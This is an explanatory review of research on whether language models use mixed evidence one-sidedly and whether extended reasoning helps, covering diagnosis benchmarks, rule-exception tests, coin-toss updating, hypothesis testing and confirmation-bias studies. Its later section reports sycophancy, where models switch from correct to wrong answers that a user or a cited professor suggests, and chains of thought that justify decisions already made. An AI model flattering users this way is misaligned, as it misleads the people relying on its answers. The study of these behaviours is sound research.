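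Reasoning-tuned models did not consistently do better than ordinary ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored below DeepSeek V3, the ordinary model from the same company, but a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on R1's reasoning scored above the original. Every model was prompted to think step by step and give a rationale before its answer, so this comparison is only between longer and shorter reasoning. A more detailed prompt, which had models summarise each study's design and grade its quality, lowered DeepSeek V3's score by nearly 20 points and did not fix the weakness on poor evidence.

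Formatting lowered some scores. Eight of the 24 models gave a valid answer less than 60% of the time, and DeepSeek V3 got no credit on the question about umbilical cords because it put its correct answer in bold. Even among valid answers, only 58% were right on average. These results date from May 2025 and include none of today's strongest models. Newer models also overreacted to mixed results in the biology experiments of Igoe and colleagues.

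### Failing to ask and failing to weigh

The models in SUP-MIMIC and MedEvidence received all their evidence in the prompt. A model that talks to a patient can also go wrong by failing to ask for evidence. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) separated errors in gathering evidence from errors in using it, with 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In one condition, the model received the whole case. In the other, it began with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint, and had up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient and order tests. The patient answered only what the model asked, and tests returned only results from the original case.

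In a third condition, each model diagnosed the patients from their conversations with GLM 5.3 Flash, the best questioner. The table shows the share of diagnoses that were correct or partly correct. The first four models used built-in reasoning at its default setting, and the other three have no built-in reasoning.

| Model | Whole case | Own questions | GLM's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
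| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

Ravenda and colleagues conclude that models struggle mainly with gathering evidence. This is clearly true of GPT-6 Luna, which failed on 16% of cases when it had all the evidence and on another 37% when it had to ask for it. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures are 42% and 34%, so most of its failures cannot be due to missing evidence. Those failures could still come from a lack of medical knowledge rather than poor weighing of the evidence, because a model that has never learned about a rare disease cannot diagnose it from any record.

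GLM's conversations helped every other model, and the gap between the best and worst shrank from 32.5 to 11.4 percentage points. Part of this gain may come from GLM's interpretation of scans and other images, which the conversations included as written descriptions, rather than from better questions. Every model still did worse than when it had the whole case, so GLM had also failed to uncover important evidence.

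Asking more questions did not reliably improve diagnoses. Conversations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were usually slightly longer than successful ones. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all 50 turns, but their accuracy differed by more than 20 points. Ravenda and colleagues suggest that some models settle on an early hypothesis and never look for evidence against it. That would make their search for evidence one-sided, but the study did not measure whether the questions sought supporting or opposing evidence.

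The four models with built-in reasoning did better in both main conditions. They are also newer and mostly larger than the other three, so the comparison does not show what reasoning contributed.

### Scoring and training against cherry-picking

Mu and colleagues scored how much of the evidence a model uses in its reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 2. In the chest-pain case, a model scores 2 if it cites the crushing pain and the ECG and also explains that the painless breathing and normal legs make an embolism less likely. It scores 1 if it cites only the pain and the ECG. It scores 0 for "cherry-picking". In their example of this, the ECG is normal instead, but the model still diagnoses a heart attack from the typical pain and doesn't mention the ECG.

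Three language models did the scoring on this and four other criteria, such as logical coherence. Human experts checked 500 of the scores, and about 74% were within half a point of their own. But the test included only cases that the model had answered correctly, so it left out every case in which cherry-picking led to a wrong diagnosis, which is where it does the most harm.

They also trained a model to reason more completely. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rationale for each training case, and three other models broke it into links between medical facts, such as "biopsy confirms cancer". Links that at least two models found went into an evidence graph. A program then traced the links backwards from the correct diagnosis and kept only those that led to it. Where the graph had both a direct link and a longer route between the same two facts, the program dropped the direct link.

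The training had two stages. Llama 3.1 8B first learned from reasoning written out from the full graphs. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reproducing the smaller graphs, with a score made up of three parts:

- half for mentioning the facts in the graph
- 30% for linking them correctly
- 20% for joining those links into one connected argument

If the model covered 80% of the facts and reproduced three of four links, two of them connected, it would score 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.725. This score made up 30% of the total reward, while a correct answer made up 60% and correct formatting 10%. A model could get 70% of the reward without reproducing any of the argument, but this scheme is still stricter than rewarding only the answer and format.

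On open-ended questions from real case reports, the model's accuracy rose from 17% to 29% after the first stage, but only to 32% after the second, which used the graph-based reward. The finished model scored 8.64 out of 10 for reasoning across the five criteria, compared with 7.89 for MedReason-8B, the next best. AlphaMed-8B, which another team trained with rewards for correct answers, matched the finished model on one set of medical exam questions but scored only 0.98 out of 2 for logical coherence. In one example, it named the diagnosis before analysing the evidence, then repeated it as the conclusion.

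The reward does not directly favour covering both sides, because the graph keeps only facts with a path to the correct diagnosis. In the chest-pain case, the patient's normal legs count against an embolism. The program drops that finding from the graph, and the model earns no credit for using it, unless the rationale also links ruling out an embolism to the diagnosis of a heart attack.

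## Experiments that compare answers with and without extended reasoning

Researchers can test how extended reasoning affects one-sidedness by running the same model on the same questions with extended reasoning on and off. This avoids the differences in size, age and training that complicate comparisons between separate models.

The effect of extended reasoning depends on the task. With it, one model almost stopped neglecting contradicting evidence when applying rules with exceptions, and three models gave coin tosses their proper weight. But it didn't help models discount impossible statistics, and it made them look for contrary evidence less often in a number-guessing game.

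### Rules with exceptions

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested nine models on rules that hold unless something overrides them, such as "heavy blocks are normally on the table". If block A is heavy, the model should conclude that it is on the table. If the model then learns that block A is an exception to the rule, it should change its answer to "no", but if it learns instead that block A is red, it should keep its answer.

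The test uses chains of rules about things with invented names, such as "Kitylu", so a model cannot answer from memory. The model receives the facts one at a time. After each one, it answers "yes", "no" or "unknown", and then says whether the fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect.

Sadhu and colleagues looked at the updates that arrived when a model's last answer was "yes", and calculated

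bias gap = accuracy after supporting updates − accuracy after contradicting updates.

A model that handles both kinds of update equally well scores 0. The table shows six of the ten configurations tested, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Correct after supporting updates | Correct after contradicting updates | Bias gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Not enabled | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.935 |
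| Qwen3-32B | Off | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.670 |
| GPT-5-mini | On | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Not reasoning-tuned | 69.7% | 14.9% | 0.548 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Not enabled | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.088 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.008 |

Extended reasoning nearly eliminated the gap between Qwen3-32B's accuracy on supporting and contradicting updates. Most of the change came from a 57-percentage-point rise in accuracy on contradicting updates, but about a seventh came from lower accuracy on supporting ones. Reasoning also made the model less sensitive to negative wording. When a conclusion had already failed and a new fact sounded negative but changed nothing, Qwen3-32B wrongly said that the fact weakened the conclusion 79% of the time without reasoning and 35% with it.

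The prompt told the models to output only the answer word, so Qwen3-32B wrote no reasoning when extended reasoning was off. A short chain of thought might also have closed much of the gap.

Even with reasoning on, GPT-5-mini correctly identified 95% of the contradicting updates as weakening the conclusion but gave the right answer after only 20% of them. It seems to have classified the updates correctly without changing its answers to match, although some of its wrong answers may have been "unknown" rather than "yes". When the correct answer changed between the first question and the last, GPT-5-mini kept its first answer only 2% of the time. In a chain of rules, "unknown" can also be a reasonable reply. If heavy blocks are normally on the table and things on the table are normally dusty, learning that block A is not on the table leaves open whether it is dusty.

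A high gap could also reflect a tendency to say "yes" rather than attachment to an earlier answer. A model that always said "yes" would score 1, and the measure leaves out the reverse case, in which a model answers "no" and then receives supporting evidence. GPT-5.1 scores close to 1 on these chains, but its gap of only 0.246 on a second task, about categories that inherit properties from broader ones, shows that it does not always say "yes".

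The order of the two questions also mattered. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of each fact before asking for the answer, Qwen3-32B's gap without reasoning grew to 0.816, and a Gemma 4 model that had shown no gap had one of 0.259. They did not repeat this test with reasoning on, so Qwen3-32B's near-zero gap with reasoning may also depend on the order.

### The weight of 64 coin tosses

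The coin-toss experiments by Li and colleagues concern the weight of evidence, not one-sidedness itself. If every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads on the next toss is

(old heads + new heads + 1) / (old tosses + new tosses + 2).

Suppose a model sees 64 tosses with 48 heads. The correct estimate is 49/66, or 74%. If 16 more tosses then bring only 4 heads, the correct estimate falls to 53/82, or 65%. A model that gives the 64 old tosses the weight of only 17 would start at 72%, which is close to correct, but would then fall to 51%, so its underweighting only shows up when new evidence arrives.

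Li and colleagues compared answers from three Qwen models with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, the models gave a list of 64 tosses as much weight as 17 to 30 new tosses, and a statement of the totals as much weight as 16 to 107. With reasoning, they gave each as much weight as 58 to 67 new tosses. For Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B, the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same set-up. For Qwen3.8-27B, the answers without reasoning came from a local copy and those with reasoning from a hosted service, so other differences between the two set-ups could also have affected that comparison.

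In at least 94% of the chains of thought, the model made the correction by adding the old and new counts and calculating a single proportion from the total. The answer then depended on the written count, even when that count was wrong. In one case, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that contained 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. In 179 of the 183 cases where a miscount by Qwen3.8-27B would change the answer, the model's answer matched the miscount.

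Some newer models need little or no extended reasoning for this. With extended reasoning off, Gemini 4 Argon treated 64 tosses as worth 58 to 64, whether they were listed or given as totals, although it still used some reasoning on 5% of prompts. GPT-6 Sol, also with extended reasoning off, treated a list of 64 tosses as worth 67 to 72 but the totals as worth only 39 to 49.

### Looking for counterexamples

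*Failing to Falsify* tests how models look for evidence, using a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960 for human players. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that fit a hidden rule. On each turn, the player guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers, and learns whether they fit.

Suppose the player guesses "even numbers that go up by two", while the real rule is "any increasing numbers". Testing 8, 10, 12, which is compatible with the guess, gets a "yes" and doesn't reveal the mistake. Testing 1, 2, 3, which is incompatible with the guess, also gets a "yes", and this shows that the guess is wrong. A low ratio of incompatible to compatible tests means that the player mostly looks for confirmation.

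The experimenters gave each model 80 games of up to 45 turns. They also tried a "think in opposites" prompt, telling the model to pick one property of its last three numbers and reverse it, for example by testing a decreasing sequence after an increasing one.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Rules found | Ratio | Rules found, "opposites" prompt | Ratio, "opposites" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
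| Qwen3-8B | Off | 6% | 0.35 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 21% | 0.15 | 36% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 23% | 0.72 | 29% | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 34% | 0.19 | 48% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 33% | 0.50 | 36% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 41% | 0.14 | 61% | 0.54 |

With the ordinary prompt, reasoning helped all three models find more rules but made them seek confirmation more. Qwen3-32B's share of incompatible tests fell from one in three to about one in eight. The paper's introduction associates longer reasoning with less confirmation bias, but it compares different models. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a ratio of 0.66 with reasoning, while GPT-4o, which is not reasoning-tuned, had 0.25.

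The ratio is an imperfect measure of bias. A model that answers without reasoning may accidentally propose numbers that break the rule it guessed, and these count as incompatible tests. Compatible tests can also disprove a guess if the real rule is narrower, although the rules in this game are generally broad.

Reasoning-tuned models appear to test hypotheses more often than ordinary models. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found hypothesis testing in 22% to 52% of their responses on general benchmarks, compared with 4% to 18% for ordinary models. But a model can test a hypothesis without looking for cases that would disprove it.

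The results were less consistent in a second game, in which the model places objects on a machine to work out which ones switch it on. With reasoning, the ratio rose from 0.36 to 0.44 for Qwen3-8B but fell from 0.55 to 0.34 for Qwen3-14B and from 1.00 to 0.54 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B also solved fewer of these puzzles with reasoning (57%) than without it (64%).

The "opposites" prompt worked mainly when reasoning was on. It reliably increased both the ratio and the number of rules found across the models with reasoning, but had no reliable effect on the ratio across those without. Reasoning seems to have helped the models follow an instruction to look for counterexamples, but it did not make them do so unprompted.

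Training can make the habit less dependent on the prompt. After the experimenters trained Qwen3-8B on tests and chains of thought it had produced under the "opposites" prompt, the model found more rules without the prompt. It also became better at correcting its mistakes on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. With up to five retries after a wrong answer, it solved 60% of the problems, compared with 33% for the original model. Qwen3-32B improved from 73% to 80%, which could be due to chance.

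### Biases that more reasoning did not reduce

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) varied the amount of reasoning that models could use while making management decisions. Each of 30 scenarios had two versions with the same relevant facts, but one version added an influence that should not matter. In the anchoring scenarios, for example, the influence was a number that might pull an estimate towards it. The models chose from a numbered scale, and Kraishan measured how far the influence moved their average choice. A move from option 6 to option 7.5 on an 11-point scale would give a bias score of 1.5/10, or 0.15.

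The study covered six biases and four model families, with 12,350 calls to the models. Bias scores were on average 0.031 higher with reasoning than without (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074). The interval includes zero, so reasoning may have had no effect. If reasoning did reduce bias, the reduction was probably small, because the interval extends only to a fall of 0.010, and scores without reasoning were between 0.24 and 0.29 in three of the families.

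Only two of Kraishan's four comparisons tested the same model with reasoning on and off, one using Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other GPT-5.1. The other two used DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 reasoning model, whose reasoning cannot be turned off, so Kraishan compared them with separate non-reasoning models.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 also did little reasoning. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens, which are words or parts of words, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged no more than 620, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit. The results therefore provide little evidence about long chains of thought in those two models.

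The scenarios measure how far irrelevant details sway a model, not whether it leaves out relevant evidence. Only five of the 30 concern confirmation bias, and in those the models' answers tended to shift in the opposite direction to people's. Anchoring was the only one of the six biases where they shifted in the same direction. Telling the models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring slightly in all five anchoring scenarios, though this could be chance.

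### Impossible statistics

A model may read every source and still not notice that one of them cannot be right. Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested this in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, using workplace chat threads in which four sources disagree. In one version, three sources estimate that a company keeps about 82% of its customers, while an analyst who studied 2,400 accounts estimates 49%.

The analyst gives a plausible 95% confidence interval of 46% to 52% in some threads, but 48.97% to 49.03% in others. With 2,400 accounts, the interval should extend about two percentage points either side of the estimate. The narrower interval would require more than ten million accounts.

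Pradhan and Goley measured how far each model's answer moved from the average of the other sources towards the analyst:

influence = (model's answer − others' average) / (analyst's estimate − others' average).

An answer of 65.5% is halfway between 82% and 49%, so it scores 0.5. Averaged over this scenario and two others, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 when the analyst's statistics were valid and 0.67 when they were impossible. The other five models also gave impossible statistics as much, or nearly as much, influence as valid ones. All six models used extended reasoning.

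When asked to review the analyst's claim by itself, all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Their success rates for spotting the impossible statistic in a marketing scenario were only 0% to 23%, so some of their trust in that scenario may reflect a lack of statistical knowledge.

Pradhan and Goley repeated the main experiment with reasoning off for Qwen3-32B and three Claude 4.5 models. The models showed the same failure in both modes, so reasoning neither caused nor corrected it.

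In the customer scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 29% of its chains of thought, but it still endorsed the analyst in 48% of those. In one of them, it wrote "Something seems off" and then estimated 52% to 55%, close to the analyst's 49%. It may already have leaned towards the analyst before it began to reason.

The models considered all four sources but misjudged the quality of the evidence, giving one source too much weight and the others too little.

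### Counting evidence and judging its quality

One explanation for these mixed results is that extended reasoning helps when a model can count the evidence or apply an explicit rule to it, and helps less when the model has to judge how good the evidence is. This is an inference from separate studies, none of which tested it directly.

Differences between models cannot fully explain the pattern, because four of the five main studies tested Qwen3-32B. Reasoning improved that model's answers about exceptions and coin tosses but did not correct its reliance on impossible statistics.

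The coin-toss experiments offer some support for the explanation. In some prompts, a source with a known record of accuracy stated the probability of heads, so the models had no old tosses to count. Even with reasoning, the models used different methods on these prompts. After new tosses arrived, Qwen3.8-27B disregarded the source in 54% of its chains, while Qwen3-32B most often calculated how likely the source was to be right. Qwen3.5-122B disregarded the source about as often as it combined the source's figure with the tosses.

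Pradhan and Goley also tried turning the judgement of quality into explicit rules by giving the models a checklist, which included whether the reported precision fitted the sample size. The table shows the analyst's influence before and after they added the checklist, with extended reasoning on throughout.

| Model | Impossible statistics, no checklist | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, no checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
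|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist produced general scepticism, because models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. However, the difference between trust in valid and impossible statistics grew for all six models, including from 0.01 to 0.22 for Claude Opus 4.5. Explicit rules therefore seem to have helped the models tell good evidence from bad, while also reducing their trust in good evidence. There was no matching test with reasoning off, so it is unclear how much reasoning contributed.

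GPT-5-mini is the clearest exception to the proposed explanation, since it had explicit rules and extended reasoning but still showed a bias gap of 0.668. The number-guessing game does not fully fit the explanation either, because its feedback is unambiguous, yet reasoning made the models seek contrary evidence less. Reasoning may help a model use the evidence it has without helping it decide what evidence to look for.

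The studies also differ in ways that could produce the pattern by themselves. Sadhu and colleagues allowed no written reasoning when reasoning mode was off, which may have exaggerated the benefit of turning it on. The Qwen models in the coin-toss study typically wrote thousands of tokens on a list of 64 tosses, while GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens in Kraishan's study. The studies measured different errors, from neglecting a contradiction to trusting a false statistic.

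*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) suggests another explanation. It tracks a model's probability of answering "yes" through its chain of thought, using matched versions of a case to detect bias. Reasoning mainly made the model more confident in whatever evidence it had gathered along the way. This reduced bias when the evidence was fair and increased bias when it was not. If the same applies to mixed evidence, the effect of reasoning depends on whether the model gathers evidence from both sides, not on whether the evidence can be counted.

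An experiment could test the two explanations by presenting the same evidence in two forms. One version of the warehouse file would give a likelihood ratio for each fact, and the other would describe the facts only in words. Each model would answer both versions with reasoning on and off. If the benefit of reasoning depends on countable evidence, reasoning should help more with the first version, even when the chains of thought include every fact in both.

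## Explanations for why one side drops out

A model that blames the warehouse fire on the wiring and leaves out the petrol could have gone wrong in several ways. It may have favoured an electrical fault before it began reasoning, then written only the reasons that supported that view. It may have taken that view from the user. Or it may have considered both sides in its chain of thought but left one out of its answer. Researchers have found some evidence for each explanation, but much of it comes from other tasks, such as answering quiz questions and grading mathematics. That evidence can show that a mechanism exists without showing that it causes one-sided use of evidence.

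### A leaning that shapes the reasoning

Confirmation bias is people's tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support what they already believe. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for the same pattern in Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, three small models that are not reasoning-tuned. The study mostly used multiple-choice questions about common sense.

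Wan and colleagues split the process into two stages. The model first writes a rationale from the question, then chooses an answer from the question and the rationale together. If Q is the question, R the rationale, A the answer and B the model's prior belief, then

P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B).

The belief appears in both factors, so it could distort the rationale, the use of the rationale, or both.

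They estimated the model's belief, which can't be observed directly, from the probabilities it gave each option when it answered without reasoning. They measured the strength of the belief by the entropy of these probabilities, which ranges from 0 (all the probability on one option) to 1 (an even spread), so lower entropy means a stronger belief. With two options, a 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97 and a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.47. To determine which answer a rationale supported, they had four stronger models read it and vote.

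When Mistral-7B had a strong belief, it wrote shorter rationales that explained its own answer more and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the alternatives. These rationales were also more likely to support the answer the model had given directly, and their quality had less influence on its final answer.

These correlations do not prove bias, because a confident model is often right and an easy question may need only a short rationale. Wan and colleagues got better evidence by having one model answer questions from another model's rationales. They used only questions where the rationale was sufficient to answer the question and supported a different answer from the answering model's own. The table shows how often the answering model followed the rationale.

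| Writer and reader | Questions | Strong belief | Medium belief | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, read by OLMo | CommonsenseQA | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| OLMo, read by Mistral | CommonsenseQA | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| Mistral, read by OLMo | SocialIQA | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| OLMo, read by Mistral | SocialIQA | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Readers with stronger beliefs followed the rationale less often. But the measure doesn't account for whether the rationale was correct, so a reader that rightly rejects a bad rationale counts as a failure.

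This mechanism may matter less when the evidence is already in the prompt. On one set of questions, supplying the relevant facts raised the gain from reasoning from 3.5 to 7.4 percentage points for Mistral-7B and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama 3 8B, but lowered it from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo 2 7B. For the first two models, part of the problem may therefore be which facts they recall.

Reasoning-tuned models can also make decisions early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted from a model's internal state whether it would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Altering that state to reverse the decision changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. The model then often used its chain of thought to justify the new decision instead of resisting it. Deciding whether to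 use a tool is different from judging evidence, but the result shows that a chain of thought can adapt to a decision already made.

An early leaning does not always narrow a model's reasoning. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, found that reasoning models form a preliminary guess as soon as they read a problem. When later reasoning conflicted with the guess, the models tended to reflect too much, which wastes computation but is almost the opposite of ignoring the conflict.

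Models can also give up a hypothesis readily when they can see that the evidence contradicts it. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, when the prompt included what each hypothesis predicted, six of seven models interpreted nearly all of 69 decisive results correctly and revised their hypotheses to match. Accuracy fell when the models had to work out the predictions themselves. A model might therefore leave out the untripped circuit breakers because it has not worked out that a wiring fault should have tripped them, rather than because it favours the wiring explanation.

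In the same experiments, the models also made an error in the other direction. When a result could not distinguish two hypotheses, they usually picked the one whose prediction was numerically closer. This led them to revise without good reason in 5 to 13 of 43 cases. Attachment to a prior belief would not explain these revisions.

### Initial answers that survive the reasoning

A leaning could also affect the outcome without appearing in the chain of thought. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) asked models for a direct answer, and then for an answer to the same question with a full chain of thought. They counted how often an initially wrong answer stayed the same. The models included Qwen3-8B, which is reasoning-tuned, and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, which has no extended reasoning mode.

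| Dataset | Qwen3-8B, wrong at first | Of those, same wrong answer after reasoning | Qwen3-Next-80B, wrong at first | Of those, same wrong answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 52% | 26% | 41% | 32% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 42% | 62% | 38% | 59% |
| DetectBench (finding hidden clues) | 44% | 36% | 39% | 35% |

On MuSR, Qwen3-8B repeated its initial error on about 26% of all questions. Reasoning barely improved its accuracy, leaving it wrong on 40% of questions.

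A model may repeat an error without being influenced by its initial answer, because whatever misled it the first time, such as a missing fact, may mislead it again. Shen and Yao found that separate chains from one model tend to give the same wrong answer. The number of options matters too. Many MuSR questions have only two or three, and with two options a model that is wrong twice must give the same wrong answer both times. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten. This difference may explain part of the gap between the datasets.

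A second experiment found a preference for the later answer. Shen and Yao recorded an intermediate answer at a point in the chain where Qwen3-8B was confident, then let it finish reasoning. When the intermediate and final answers differed, they asked the model to choose between them, without labels and in balanced order. On MuSR, it chose the final answer 97.7% of the time. It chose correctly 94% of the time when only the final answer was right, but never when only the intermediate answer was right. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 34 questions on which exactly one answer was right, including 18 where it was the intermediate one. On MMLU-Pro, the model chose correctly in 7% of cases where only the intermediate answer was right.

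This preference is a separate bias from the persistence of initial answers, and in some cases the two would have opposite effects. The length of the reasoning seems to cause part of the preference. Shen and Yao gave both chains to a panel of three other models, which chose the final answer in 93% of MuSR disagreements. When the panel saw summaries of similar length instead, the figure fell to 70%. If the same bias applies to mixed evidence, a model that gave opposing evidence its proper weight early on and then reasoned its way to discounting it would be unlikely to return to its earlier judgment.

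Neither experiment recorded which evidence the reasoning chains used, so neither can show that the chains left out one side. Models also do not always keep their initial predictions. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, when reasoning created or removed a bias, the model kept its initial prediction on one of two matched cases and changed it on the other.

### Checking the answer instead of the reasons

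A model may also work out an answer and then accept almost any argument that leads to it. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this by having nine reasoning-tuned models grade solutions to mathematics problems. The solutions had valid answers but flawed reasoning, which the researchers had created in one of four ways:

- removing a premise from the problem, so that the solution relied on a fact nobody had given
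- shuffling the steps
- deleting an essential step
- replacing the argument with a circular one

The models gave grades from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw. All nine solved at least 94.7% of the original problems themselves, but OpenAI's o1 noticed only 25% of the flaws and GPT-5 52%. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83%. The models caught at least 97% of the solutions with wrong answers, where the answer alone showed that the solution was wrong.

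People showed a much smaller gap. The 195 participants solved 81% of a set of easier problems and noticed the flaw in 75% of the flawed solutions. Like the models, they struggled with missing steps, where they did little better than chance.

One problem was to find how many of 60 vehicles are trucks if there are twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution stated that the answer must be 20, citing an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with the equation t + 2t = 60. Sun and colleagues count the credit for the equation as a made-up justification. The example is debatable because the solution does state in words that 20 and its double add up to 60.

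They then tested whether the valid answer caused the lenient grades, using gpt-oss-20b and three Qwen3 models whose internal activity they could edit. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and made a copy of each with the answer raised by one. While the model graded the original, they replaced its internal activity at the answer with the activity from the altered copy. The text still showed the valid answer, but the verdicts changed in 52% to 86% of cases. In their chains of thought, the models also rejected more of the solutions' steps.

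So the models had accepted bad arguments partly because the answer was valid. They did not necessarily become better at judging arguments once the valid answer was gone. They may be checking selectively in both cases, since a model that judges the answer to be wrong has a reason to look for a faulty step.

More reasoning did not correct the error in the cases gpt-oss-20b misjudged. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to estimate the probability that the model was treating a solution as valid. In the misjudged cases, this estimate started near 50% and rose above 80% just before the verdict.

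A model that had settled on the wiring might treat the warehouse evidence in the same way, accepting weak arguments for the wiring and scrutinising only those against it. But a file of mixed evidence usually lacks the definite answer that a model can calculate and look for in a mathematics problem. Sun and colleagues interpret the bias as a result of training that rewards correct answers, but they did not vary the training. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the other models on some types of flaw, so developers may already have found ways to reduce the bias.

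### A leaning supplied by the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured it by asking each question first neutrally and then with a suggested answer. The suggestion came from the user ("I think the answer is...") or from an unnamed Stanford professor. The researchers told the models either to give just an answer or to think step by step. Of the six models, only o3-mini is reasoning-tuned, and it reasons internally even when told to give just an answer.

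The table covers factual questions that the model answered correctly under the neutral prompt. It shows how often the model switched to the wrong answer that the prompt suggested.

| Model | User's view, direct answer | User's view, step by step | Professor's view, direct answer | Professor's view, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
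| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |

Reasoning step by step made five of the models less sycophantic and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more so.

Feng and colleagues also examined the chains of thought in which the three small open models (Gemma, Llama and Qwen) ended with the suggested answer. Three doctoral students described the errors in 200 chains, and GPT-4o sorted their descriptions into categories and labelled the remaining chains. On questions without a correct answer, such as moral dilemmas, the main error was one-sidedness, where the model listed only the advantages of the favoured option or only the disadvantages of the other. In other chains, the model mentioned a drawback but dismissed it as minor without giving a reason, or argued for one option and then chose the other. On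 factual questions, the most common error was to give reasoning that supported a different answer, or none, and then abruptly conclude with the suggested one.

One dilemma concerned a horror writer who felt guilty about enjoying the torture scenes that his novel needed. The user thought he should stop writing them. Qwen2.5 7B discussed ethics, mental health, creative integrity, the effect on readers and professional responsibility, and raised a concern under each. It mentioned that the scenes were crucial to the story, but only to introduce another objection, and it recommended stopping.

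The comparison with neutral prompts shows that the suggestion changed the models' answers, but not that it made their reasoning more one-sided, because the error labels cover only chains that ended in agreement. The models might argue just as one-sidedly about a dilemma when nobody has expressed a view. Sycophancy also cannot easily explain Xu's fact-checking results, because the prompt contained a claim and evidence but no opinion from the user.

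A model's leaning can change while it reasons. Feng and colleagues estimated the three open models' leanings at ten points along each chain. In cases where a model followed the suggestion after reasoning but not when answering directly, its leaning shifted gradually towards the suggestion. Some change was inevitable, because they had selected cases where the two answers differed. But the gradual shift counts against the idea that the first leaning always determines the answer.

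### Answers that ignore the reasoning, and answers that follow it too closely

Sometimes the chain of thought covers the opposing evidence but the answer does not reflect it. In tests by Sadhu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini recognised that new facts weakened a conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in one open-weight model, whose reasoning was often sound and took account of the premises, but which had committed to an answer beforehand. The evidence for this early commitment from the model's internal activity is preliminary.

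In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested how much a model's answers depend on its reasoning by deleting one sentence of it at a time and checking whether the answer changed. One set of invented film reviews contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. The table compares these reviews with others that had a single cue.

| Model | Answers changed, single cue | Answers changed, conflicting cues |
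|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 28% |
| Claude Opus | 3% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18% | 30% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 100% | 99% |

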